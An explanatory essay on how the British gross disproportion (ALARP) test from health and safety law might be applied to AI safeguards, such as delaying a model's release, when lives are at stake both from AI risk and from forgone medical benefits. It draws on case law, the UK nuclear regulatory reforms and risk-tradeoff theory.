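# When AI safeguards forgo large human benefits: the gross disproportion test with high stakes on both sides

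## The gross disproportion test and its assumption of a modest cost

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British health and safety law. It requires whoever creates a risk to take a precaution against it unless the precaution would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. A cost only somewhat larger than the benefit does not excuse them from taking the precaution. The rule began in coal mining, and regulators now apply it to factories, pipelines and nuclear plants, where the cost is usually a sum of money. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a harder kind of case, because lives may be lost as a result of the precaution itself.

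Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that can do original medical research. Its tests can't rule out a small chance that releasing the model would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The safety team thinks another year of work would reduce that chance, so the developer delays the release by a year. Critics object that the model would have discovered treatments in that year, and that people will die without them.

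Both parties could be right about the facts. A safety regulator would ordinarily favor the precaution, and seventy-odd years of case law would support that choice. Whether favoring the precaution still makes sense depends on the original reasons for doing so.

### Edwards and the two scales

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use to get around). An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, as the legal charity CASCAIDr explains in its note on the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The court therefore had to decide what that phrase meant.

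It required the owner to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the two are grossly disproportionate and the owner may leave the precaution out. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still bases its guidance on this passage. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives clear examples at the extremes. Spending £1m to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people plainly is not.

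The test favours precaution largely because the burden of proof falls on the duty-holder (the person or firm legally responsible for controlling the risk). HSE presumes that the duty-holder will take a precaution unless they can show why not, so if the evidence is unclear, they must take it. They must also weigh the risk against the cost in advance, so the absence of an accident doesn't justify a careless decision. Bampton (2025), in *ALARP*, a conference talk on the standard, quotes the part of the judgment that places this computation before the accident. The court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should get. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, opens its account with that passage.

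Parliament later wrote "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Risk specialists prefer the acronym ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE treats the two terms as equivalent.

The test applies mainly to a middle range of risks. In HSE's framework, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes it, society will not accept risks above this range even after the duty-holder has done everything reasonably practicable. Risks below it are "broadly acceptable", and regulators stop pushing for more precautions. For the public, this lower region is around a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

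### The formula, with numbers in it

A 2004 draft of HSE's checklist for inspectors, which the pipeline operators' association keeps as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), reduces the test to one line. A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if

$$\frac{\text{sacrifice}}{\text{value of the averted risk}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

The disproportion factor multiplies the value of the averted risk before that value is compared with the sacrifice. With a factor of 1, the formula is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a precaution is justified if the value of the risk it averts exceeds the sacrifice. A factor above 1 is a deliberate bias toward safety.

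Suppose a plant stores flammable solvent (all figures here are illustrative). Each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of an explosion that would kill the 20 people who work there. An automatic shut-off system would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000.

- The system lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by 4 in 10,000. Multiplied by 20 workers, that is 0.008 deaths averted per year, or 0.2 over a working life of 25 years.
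- At £2m for each death averted, the averted risk is worth £400,000.
- The system costs £1.2m, but it will also save the firm £200,000 in lost stock and repairs. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, subtracts such savings, so the sacrifice is £1m.

The system's net cost is 2.5 times its benefit, so the system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a disproportion factor of 3, the firm must install it anyway. If the net cost had been £1.4m, the ratio would have been 3.5 and the firm could have refused.

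(The answer is more fragile than it looks. HSE's method discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, which cuts the £400,000 to roughly £335,000 and moves the ratio to almost exactly 3. This is the sort of thing HSE has in mind when it tells duty-holders to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion survives.)

### Where the factors come from

The 3 in that example is a real rule of thumb. HSE's nuclear directorate starts from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public, according to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis. These figures go back to HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's directorate for hazardous installations uses similar figures.

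They carry less authority than their precision suggests. The same principles acknowledge that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no algorithm for deciding this, and inspectors judge case by case. A duty-holder can't use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving a measure out, or to undercut established good practice.

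HSE announced on a page dated June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003. The page gives no date for the review to finish. HSE added that it did not intend to change the principles in its framework for tolerable risk, so the review may change little beyond how the guidance is presented.

The stronger pressure on the test comes from the nuclear industry, which challenges the word "gross" itself. In 2011 a judge of the UK Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that refers only to what is reasonably practicable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, revived the remark when the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality. The government had appointed the Taskforce to speed up nuclear building.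 (Nail's law firm had proposed substantively the same wording to the panel, so this is an advocate's account.) According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the new test would weigh the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty, relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The chambers' lawyers expect that such a change could extend to every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

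Ministers have so far promised something narrower. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) commits them to defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, with a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes by the end of the year. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the outer deadline for the whole package of reforms.

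### Why the lean does little harm in a factory

In the solvent plant example, the firm spent £1m to buy £400,000 worth of safety, which is a loss of £600,000 by ordinary accounting. Why should the law tolerate that?

The gross disproportion test is reasonable partly because it limits how much a firm can lose. With a factor of 3, a firm never has to pay more than three times what the safety is worth, so at most two-thirds of the spending is wasted. With a factor of 10, the maximum rises to nine-tenths, which is a lot. In either case, the firm can calculate the largest possible loss from the contractor's quote before it signs.

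It also matters who pays. The firm chose to store solvent and earns the profit from storing it, while the workers bear the danger. If somebody has to absorb an error in the sum, there is a fair argument for picking the party that created the risk. (Some of the cost will reach customers through prices. That spreads it thinly, and no customer is hurt.)

Overspending is also easier to repair than underspending. A firm that spends too much on a shut-off valve can make up the loss from later earnings, but one that spends too little may kill twenty people, and no later earnings will make up for that. It is therefore sensible to bias the decision against the permanent mistake, and it hardly matters whether the bias is a factor of 2 or 3.

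Even in industry these conditions hold only roughly. The ceiling applies to each measure separately, and the costs of many measures add up. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, and cites the target for public radiation exposure near nuclear sites. Regulators divided a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death by the standard estimate of a 5% risk of death per sievert, which gave a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural background and medical procedures. The Taskforce objects that plants pay heavily to stay under a target that gives the public no extra protection. It adds that the country gets its low-carbon power later as a result, which is a different kind of cost from the money spent on safety measures.

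### Three claims that the ordinary case leaves out

Critics of AI safeguards make the complaint on a far larger scale. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers AI risk by blocking uses, limiting access, or delaying training or release. A forgone benefit is a good that people would have received without the safeguard but now receive late or never. The critics' case consists of three claims about what people forgo.

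1. *Delay costs lives.* If a model would have found a treatment in March and the developer releases it the following March, some patients die in between. They didn't create the AI risk, and money can't compensate them afterwards. In the language of risk regulation this is a transferred risk: the safeguard moves danger from one group of people to another.
2. *Delay slows science.* Discoveries feed later discoveries, so a year's delay in a general research tool may hold back work that nobody has yet thought of. There is no contractor's quote for this. The cost may be finite, but the developer can't read it off anything.
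3. *Delay leaves other existential risks standing.* Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are part of the background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes, and that risk keeps running while AI waits. If advanced AI would help to reduce it, then a safeguard against one existential catastrophe prolongs exposure to another.

The third claim weakens the industrial reasoning most. In the solvent plant, favoring safety meant giving extra weight to the graver loss. If extinction is possible on both sides, it is no longer obvious which side counts as "safety", and weighting one side by a factor of 10 requires a justification that was not needed in *Edwards*.

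HSE's principles make the problem worse because they let the disproportion factor rise with the size of the risk, so an existential risk from AI ought to attract a very high one. Nothing in them lowers the factor when the sacrifice is grave, presumably because they were written with financial costs in mind.

None of this shows that any particular safeguard leads to more deaths. The losses could be large, or small enough that the old reasoning still applies with little change.

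### What counts as an AI safeguard

British safety law already covers some uses of AI. Minutes of a January 2026 board meeting of the regulator (HSE, 2026) record that duty-holders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI. This duty applies to a warehouse that installs AI-driven forklifts. Deciding whether to release a general-purpose model is very different from managing workplace risks, so the test is used here as a standard of judgement borrowed from safety law.

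The borrowing is plausible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which is much the same burden the mine owner carried. But the target in the paper's illustrative sketch is a fixed ceiling: less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That ceiling doesn't take into account what is given up to meet it, so it is the same whether the safeguard takes an afternoon's work or means forgoing a year of medical research.

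The benefits forgone vary with the safeguard. The narrowest kind is a use restriction, where the public has the model but it refuses certain requests, such as help with engineering a virus. Those who lose benefits are mostly legitimate researchers in the blocked field. Limited access is broader. A developer may open a model only to vetted organisations, or let people use it through the company's own servers without publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy could run or alter. Some users still get the benefits, and others get less or nothing.

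Delayed release, the measure in the opening case, temporarily withholds a finished model from everyone outside the company, though the company's staff may keep using it. A general pause stops every developer from training more capable models. No rival can then fill the gap, so everyone waits longer for whatever those models would have contributed, in medicine or any other field.

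## Whether lost public benefits count as a sacrifice in law

Suppose the developer in the opening case would rather release its medical research model now than wait a year. It concedes that waiting would lower the risk, but argues that the delay is grossly disproportionate because patients will die in the meantime. Can it rely on those deaths under the gross disproportion test?

British law has no rule written for deaths that occur because a safeguard forgoes a public benefit. They might count as part of the sacrifice, as a new risk that reduces the safety gain, or as a matter for an earlier decision about whether to allow the activity. The choice affects the result because the disproportion factor multiplies the averted risk but not the sacrifice. With a factor of 10, a death on the sacrifice side has a tenth of the weight of a death on the risk side.

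### What the duty-holder gives up

HSE tells its inspectors to count the sacrifice as money, time and trouble, minus the duty-holder's own savings. This measure does not include losses the precaution causes to people outside the firm.

HSE does look beyond the firm when it counts benefits, which include lives saved and public savings such as lower costs for the emergency services. It would count a fire brigade call-out avoided by a shut-off valve, for example. But if fitting the valve stopped a factory from making a medicine for a month, HSE would not count the harm to patients who went without it.

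Lost public benefits may count indirectly, through prices. A drug maker that halts production loses revenue from sales, and an AI developer could point to salaries, idle computers and a year of lost subscription revenue. But this values the benefit at what customers would have paid the developer, which may be a small fraction of what a treatment is worth to the person who needs it. Oddly, a developer that planned to give its model to hospitals for free would have a smaller sacrifice to show, even if the delay led to the same number of deaths.

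"Trouble" is the vaguest word in the formula, so it is the most likely to cover a public loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce notes that regulators have sometimes used the word in judging whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. That is a weak precedent, and the Taskforce doesn't build on it, concluding instead that ALARP does not explicitly include wider social benefits.

Its example is Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction. One of the station's reactors should generate about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that much from gas would emit about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon, with significant effects on people's health. Ministers can take this into account when they decide how much risk society should tolerate, but an inspector deciding whether the reactor needs another filter cannot. HSE's own framework leaves such matters to ministers.

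Dividing the work this way is reasonable. An inspector who weighed national emissions against each filter would be making energy policy one filter at a time, and the inspector at the next plant might make a different policy. But the lost benefit may never be considered. If ministers set a general level of tolerable risk and leave it unchanged for twenty years, nobody is responsible for noticing the combined effect of the precautions.

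Delay counts as a sacrifice when the duty-holder pays for it. At Winfrith, contractors had to remove asbestos from an old reactor building before anyone could dismantle the core. After four years of progress, a change of regulators led to the approved work plan being withdrawn. The site lost 12 months, which cost about £4m in staff and contractors and another £4.5m from postponing the next phase. If a proposed safety measure had caused the same delay, the operator could have counted all £8.5m as sacrifice, but not any loss to the public.

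Reformers noticed this gap early. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*, the taskforce found in its interim report that decision-makers gave too little thought to the indirect costs of regulatory delay. The taskforce wanted them to judge safety interventions by their wider economic and social effects as well.

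### Risk that a precaution moves onto other people

HSE does count one kind of harm that a precaution causes. If the precaution transfers risk to other people, the duty-holder must offset the added risk against the precaution's benefit.

Its example is a site that stores a hazardous substance in bulk. The firm could switch to drums and keep less of the substance on site, which would make the neighbours safer, but operators would face some danger each time they changed the drums over. The firm must subtract the operators' extra risk from the neighbours' gain. The added risk counts only to the extent that the duty-holder controls it.

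The term "transferred risk" fits deaths from a delayed treatment less well than it seems to, though critics of AI safeguards could apply it. HSE's guidance concerns hazards that arise from the duty-holder's own work, and the drum operators face a danger that the firm creates by changing its storage. A cancer patient was in danger before the developer trained the model, and withholding it leaves that danger unchanged. The developer also has little control over whether a promising molecule reaches patients, since other people run the trials, license the drug and pay for it.

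The developer might reply that it controls the one step that matters, the release. The patient would have lived if the developer had acted differently, and it is little consolation to the patient that the disease came first. This is a serious moral argument, but it would make every firm with a useful product the controller of every problem the product might solve, which HSE's wording doesn't support.

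Withdrawing a model from people who already depend on it differs from delaying its release. Suppose a hospital has reorganised its cancer screening around an AI system and let its old procedures lapse. If the developer switches the system off overnight as a precaution, it exposes patients to a danger they did not face the day before, and which it could have reduced by giving notice. This looks much more like the example of the drums. The guidance therefore supports a stronger argument against abrupt withdrawal than against delayed release, even if the same number of people die in both cases.

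Each nuclear duty-holder must reduce the risks from the hazards it controls, but no one has a duty to keep the total risk low. The Taskforce describes a dockyard where a delay in safety improvements could affect the safety of operations at sea. It wants a "controlling mind" for each programme: the Ministry of Defence for warheads and submarines, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for old civil sites. The UK government has agreed to set up such arrangements by the end of 2027. An AI equivalent would need a far wider remit, covering both model releases and medical research.

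### Deciding whether the activity is worth having

Radiological protection has a separate stage for benefits, before anyone argues about individual precautions. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system British law follows, has three principles:

- *Justification.* Nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit.
- *Optimisation.* Doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking into account economic and societal factors.
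- *Dose limitation.* No individual's dose may exceed a fixed limit. In Britain the yearly limits are 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for members of the public.

The British version of the first principle, regulatory justification, compares the benefit to individuals or society with the harm to health. Its legal basis is the regulations on justifying practices that involve ionising radiation. Burges Salmon's *Nuclear specific DCO reforms* discusses these regulations among the rules that the Taskforce wants to streamline. Ministers plan to obtain an early decision that light water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, are justified as a class, and then to simplify the process for other types of reactor.

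Public benefits get proper weight at this stage, but they can't justify an unlimited risk to any one person. Once a type of reactor has passed, its operator must still optimise, and must still keep a neighbour's dose under the limit however much carbon the reactor saves.

The wording of optimisation is also broader than that of ALARP. It includes "societal factors", which have no counterpart in the *Edwards* list of money, time and trouble, so a lawyer arguing for a public benefit would much prefer the radiological wording. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, nevertheless considers optimisation and ALARP broadly equivalent.

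A justification stage would suit narrow AI systems, such as one that only reads mammograms. It would be harder to apply to general-purpose models because the activity being justified keeps changing. A light water reactor generates electricity for its whole life, whereas a general-purpose model may help one user design a vaccine and another engineer a virus, and next year's version may be better at both. A finding of net benefit would go out of date quickly, and someone would have to keep renewing it.

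### The fire engine cases

Judges in negligence claims have been more willing to consider the purpose of a risky activity, most clearly in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954).

In July 1951 the fire station at Watford received a call about a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle two or three hundred yards away. The station had a lifting jack on small wheels, weighing between 100 and 150 kg. The only vehicle fitted to carry it was out on other work. The officer in charge told his men to take the jack on an ordinary lorry, which had nothing they could tie it to. On the way the driver braked suddenly, and the jack moved and badly injured the leg of a fireman, William Watt.

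Watt sued the council that employed him. His lawyer argued that the council should have had a suitable vehicle available whenever it used the jack. Failing that, the lawyer argued, the officer should have telephoned the station at St Albans, seven miles away, which would have added about ten minutes. The judges rejected both arguments and Watt lost.

Courts already balanced a risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and Lord Justice Denning said they must also balance it against the end to be achieved. He said Watt would undoubtedly have won if the same accident had happened in a commercial business with no emergency. He considered saving "life or limb" a very different end from making a profit, and one that justified considerable risk.

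Another of the judges, Lord Justice Singleton, relied on *Daborn v Bath Tramways*, a 1946 decision in which Lord Justice Asquith had treated the importance of a purpose as relevant to what counts as reasonable care. As an example, Asquith said that if every train in the country were limited to five miles an hour, there would be fewer accidents, but national life would become intolerably slow. This goes further than Denning did, because most trains are not used for rescues. Asquith had in mind a diffuse public loss, the kind that critics of AI safeguards complain about.

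(Asquith also wrote the passage about money, time or trouble in *Edwards*, three years later. He did not put the purpose of coal mining on the scales there. Perhaps he thought that the mining statute left no room for it, or perhaps a roof fall in a mine road simply didn't raise the question.)

An AI developer doesn't fit neatly on either side of Denning's contrast, since it sells subscriptions and may also find a cancer drug. Its situation also differs greatly from the facts of *Watt*. The firemen knew that a particular woman was under a particular vehicle, and the cautious alternative would have delayed her rescue by ten minutes. The danger fell on men who had chosen a dangerous job and, in Singleton's words, "were prepared to take that risk". Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have made no such choice.

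Denning himself mentioned a closer comparison, in which the danger falls largely on other road users. He agreed that fire engines, ambulances and doctors' cars should not drive through red lights, because the risk is too great even when a life is at stake. A life-saving purpose therefore strengthens the case for taking a risk, but a large enough risk can still outweigh that purpose.

### Desirable activities and civil claims

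Half a century later, Parliament put this reasoning into section 1 of the *Compensation Act 2006*. In a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty, a court deciding whether the defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it might prevent a "desirable activity" from taking place at all, to a particular extent or in a particular way. The court may also consider whether the requirement might discourage people from taking on functions connected with the activity. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, the section reflects the approach that the higher courts were already taking.

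That wording would cover most AI safeguards. A pause stops an activity, limited access reduces its extent, and a use restriction changes how people can do it. But Section 1 does not define "desirable", and the word "may" leaves a judge free to consider the lost activity and give it no weight.

The larger limitation is that section 1 governs civil claims, in which an injured person seeks compensation. HSE enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act through the criminal law, and section 1 does not cover criminal courts or inspectors. A judge hearing an injured person's claim could therefore consider what good a missing precaution would have prevented, while an inspector assessing the same omission could consider only money, time and trouble.

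The civil route is also poorly suited to the worst AI risks because it begins after the injury, and an existential catastrophe may leave no claimant and no court. So although civil law is the part of British law most open to arguments about lost benefits, it has the least to do with preventing extinction.

### An "unjustified gloss"

A less strict test for refusing precautions would not, by itself, bring lost benefits into the calculation. The debate in Britain has tended to treat these two issues as one, and the case usually cited is *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (UK Supreme Court, 2011).

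Lord Mance made the "unjustified gloss" remark in paragraph 84 of the judgment, which Burges Salmon quotes. He offered it as his own view, and the Taskforce reports that lawyers disagree about whether it is binding. The Taskforce also found the older cases inconsistent. Some required a precaution unless its cost was disproportionate to the risk, and later ones added the word "gross".

Suppose Lord Mance is right and the disproportion factor falls to about 1. The solvent plant could then refuse to spend £1m on £400,000 worth of safety. The AI developer would also get an easier comparison, but it would still be comparing the risk with its own money, time and trouble. The patients would be no more visible than before. (If a court did find a way to count them, it would matter less on which side of the scales they went, because the factor would no longer magnify one side.)

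### Recommendation 8

The Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review* (November 2025) proposed changing both how far the gross disproportion test favours safety and which factors count. It is the closest thing Britain has to a current precedent for weighing forgone benefits in safety law.

The Taskforce gave partly practical reasons for Recommendation 8, which proposes replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality. Other countries don't use gross disproportion, and duty-holders seldom calculate the costs. Most instead argue qualitatively that their risks are ALARP. The Taskforce wants them to use cost-benefit analysis more widely and to include the effects of significant delays.

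Most of the factors in the new test are familiar, such as the likelihood of harm and the cost of the measure. The last is whether a precaution could stop a desirable activity, wholly or partly, or change how people carry it on. This factor copies section 1 of the Compensation Act nearly word for word, but would apply it to the standard that regulators enforce instead of to civil claims. It would also carry more legal force, because a civil court *may* consider the lost activity, whereas under Recommendation 8 the list *shall* determine what is proportionate.

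If Parliament enacted that clause for every industry, an AI developer with duties under the 1974 Act could cite delayed medical research directly. The developer would still have to win the argument, because the clause would list a lost activity alongside the scale of the possible harm and the number of people who might suffer it, with no rule for weighing them against each other. If the risk were existential, both of those other factors would weigh heavily against the developer.

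Recommendation 6 would have ministers define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, on the ground that this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity. The Taskforce says regulators have been making that judgement by default because government failed to. Ministers would then direct ONR to treat risks at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. The benefits would help determine that level in advance, so operators would not have to prove them again for each safety measure.

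### What ministers have promised

The government replied in March 2026, having already accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle. It went further than the Taskforce on public benefits in one respect. It conceded that ONR cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power in its decisions, and promised legislation to let it consider "strategic factors" (national security, climate and economic growth). An annex gives energy, national security and economic growth as examples. Neither list mentions health. Lives saved by cleaner air could presumably count under climate, but if an AI regulator followed this model, someone would have to add medicine to the list.

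Its commitment on gross disproportion is harder to pin down. The main text promises a statutory definition of the term, while the annex promises to clarify "proportionality", having regard to the changes that the Taskforce suggested. Keeping gross disproportion and explaining it is quite different from replacing it, and the response doesn't settle whether the desirable activity clause survives. (The drafting will need care. In summarising the present law, the response requires measures unless the *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to the cost, which is the wrong way round.)

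Ministers added the condition that no option they take forward may reduce the protection of workers and the public. The promised consultation with industry and trade unions is meant to ensure this. Ministers also promised an expert panel on tolerable risk in the nuclear sector, due to finish by June. Its task included judging whether HSE's framework adequately balances nuclear risks against the benefits of nuclear technology. The panel could not reopen the framework for other industries, so its conclusions would not automatically apply to AI.

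The timetable has slipped since then. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but in late July 39 Essex Chambers could find very little information about its contents. Its lawyers thought the bill might have to amend the 1974 Act or create a new power to give Recommendation 8 a clear legal basis. By September the Prime Minister and Chancellor who had launched the reforms had left office, and World Nuclear News reported that the regulators had sent their plans to a new Chancellor, John Healey.

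The Centre for British Progress, which has been tracking the reforms, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) describes these 10 as "implemented", which overstates the finding. Bradstock's article of 21 November still gives the end of 2027 as the target for the whole overhaul, and mentions neither a published bill nor a new definition of gross disproportion.

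Regulators have moved faster on guidance, which they can change without Parliament. ONR consulted from 27 July to 18 September on new Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The final version is due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The consultation document lists the risk framework among the subjects under revision (ONR, 2026). Until the law changes, the industry also has the UK Government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* ("best available techniques", the environmental counterpart of ALARP). They leave the duty-holder responsible for balancing safety and environmental demands under the existing legal duty.

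### The critics of the nuclear reform

Most of the public controversy has been about wildlife and landscapes. Early in 2026, 39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR* identified Recommendations 11, 12 and 19, on protected habitats and national parks, as the centre of the controversy. Recommendation 8 has attracted less attention, although it could affect far more industries.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, made a broader criticism in October 2026. Their policy brief, reposted as nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argues that the government's programme relies on assumptions where it needs evidence. They say the government plays down safety risks, denies trade-offs, and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They also suspect a military motive, because civil nuclear spending helps sustain the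 industrial base that builds Britain's submarines, at a cost of more than £5 billion a year.

Anyone who claims a lost benefit needs to say what would have happened otherwise. The Taskforce reached its figure of 4.8 million tonnes of carbon by assuming that gas would replace the missing reactor. If wind farms would replace some of it, the public loses less from the safety rules that delay the reactor than the Taskforce implies. The party claiming a lost benefit usually has an interest in making the alternative look as bad as possible.

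The critics can fairly challenge what the government says about trade-offs. On habitats, the government denies that protecting nature conflicts with building on time and on budget. On safety, it similarly promises proportionality with no loss of protection. Both claims could be true if the precautions in question achieve almost nothing, as in the Taskforce's best examples. In one, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, so dropping the filters would barely reduce public safety.

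But a test that never reduces protection can only remove precautions like the filters. When a measure both prevents real harm and blocks a real benefit, somebody loses whether it is kept or dropped, and the government's condition would seem to prevent the desirable activity clause from ever changing the outcome. The AI developer faces this situation if its safety team is right that a year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe and its critics are right about the patients.

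## How the test works when lives are lost on both sides

If a court or regulator did agree to consider the patients' deaths, it would have to choose where to count them in the formula, and that choice could decide the case.

- $R$ is the number of lives the safeguard should save on average: the cut in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill. Cutting the chance of a billion deaths by one in ten million gives an $R$ of 100.
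- $L$ is the number of lives forgone because of the safeguard, also on average.
- $c$ is every other cost, converted into lives. At £2m for each death averted, the figure from the solvent plant, £100m comes to 50 lives.
- $D$ is the disproportion factor.

All lives count equally here, whatever the person's age. There are three ways to fit $L$ into the test.

1. *Ignoring.* The sacrifice is $c$ alone, so the duty-holder may refuse the safeguard if $c > D \times R$. HSE's list of money, time and trouble gives this result.
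2. *Sacrifice.* The forgone lives join the other costs, and the duty-holder may refuse if $L + c > D \times R$.
3. *Netting.* The real safety benefit is $R - L$, so the duty-holder may refuse if $c > D \times (R - L)$. If $L$ is at least as large as $R$, there is no benefit left to multiply, and the duty-holder may refuse whatever the other costs are.

Rearranging each condition so that $R$ stands alone makes the difference easier to see:

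$$\text{ignoring: } \frac{c}{D} > R \qquad \text{sacrifice: } \frac{L + c}{D} > R \qquad \text{netting: } L + \frac{c}{D} > R$$

The sacrifice rule divides both the money and the forgone lives by $D$. Netting divides only the money, so each forgone life counts in full.

Here are two cases, both with $D = 10$.

| Rule | $R=100$, $L=300$, $c=50$ | $R=310$, $L=300$, $c=150$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 50 is below 1,000: must take it | 150 is below 3,100: must take it |
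| Sacrifice | 350 is below 1,000: must take it | 450 is below 3,100: must take it |
| Netting | $R - L$ is −200: may refuse | 150 is above 100: may refuse |

In the left-hand case, the safeguard saves 100 lives and forgoes 300. Two of the rules require it anyway, at a net loss of 200 lives and £100m. The sacrifice rule would still require it with up to 950 lives forgone. So taking the patients into account isn't enough if a court puts them on the cost side, because the factor can discount their lives until they don't affect the decision.

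The right-hand case shows a problem with netting. The safeguard saves ten lives on balance and costs £300m, which is £30m a life, or fifteen times the going rate, so refusing it looks sensible. But if $R$ rises from 310 to 316, a change of 2%, netting requires the safeguard. HSE warns its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so nobody could tell 310 from 316. The disproportion factor makes this worse because it multiplies the error in $R - L$ along with the difference. HSE usually advises taking the precaution in doubtful cases, but that advice assumes the precaution is the option that saves lives.

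Netting is therefore the right rule when the gap between $R$ and $L$ is wide, and close to useless when they nearly tie.

### Trading one risk for another

Safety specialists faced this problem long before AI. The UK Ministry of Defence (2013), in a leaflet on ALARP, lists the sacrifice as money, time, trouble "and capability". When a precaution grounds a helicopter, the armed forces lose the work it would have done, which may include rescuing people. Under the ministry's wording, that loss counts as part of the sacrifice, as it does under the sacrifice rule.

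The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wanted to weigh the deaths and injuries a safeguard prevents against those it causes. *Looking Beyond ALARP* (Kletz, 2004) describes how the chemical company ICI was sending a dilute solution 200 miles by road. Concentrating it first would have cut the cost by 80%, but the concentrate was corrosive and might hurt somebody if a crash split the tank. Some of his colleagues thought ICI should keep paying for the dilute version, since it could reasonably afford to. Kletz calculated that the concentrate would need fewer tanker journeys, which would prevent one ordinary road death every twelve years. (Britain then had about 3,500 road deaths a year, and on average less than one was caused by the contents of a chemical or petrol tanker.) ICI switched to the concentrate, although strictly it had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injury from a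 spill.

Kletz's example from the Sellafield nuclear site is closer to the AI case, because the extra deaths would have come from losing what the plant produced. A fault in the fuel reprocessing plant could have raised the risk to its workers enough to justify a shutdown. Nuclear power stations would then have had to cut output, and the country would have burned more coal. Kletz asked whether anyone had counted the added risk to coalminers. The committee's chairman replied that this would be going too far.

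Kletz also quotes a railway safety executive, R. I. Muttram, who proposed making netting a legal requirement. Regulators would have to assess the total effect of a new railway measure, including the effect on any passengers who switched to the roads because of it, and could act only if the measure made people safer on balance.

The American scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed the general theory. Their *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) distinguished the target risk, which a precaution is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which it increases. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) restates their model with a curve that plots protection against one risk against protection against the other. A regulator with limited resources can move along the curve, gaining protection against one risk and losing it against the other. It can also look for a "risk-superior"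 option, which pushes the whole curve outward and allows more protection against both risks.

Car airbags illustrate both moves. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Netting gives 132 lives saved, but that figure doesn't show that everyone killed was a child. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag would protect both groups better.

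A rule for accepting or refusing one safeguard only compares the options already being considered, so applying it won't reveal a better alternative like the smart airbag. Besides releasing the model fully or waiting a year, the developer in the opening case might be able to let vetted hospitals use it on the company's own servers. That could keep some of the medical benefit at a fraction of the risk.

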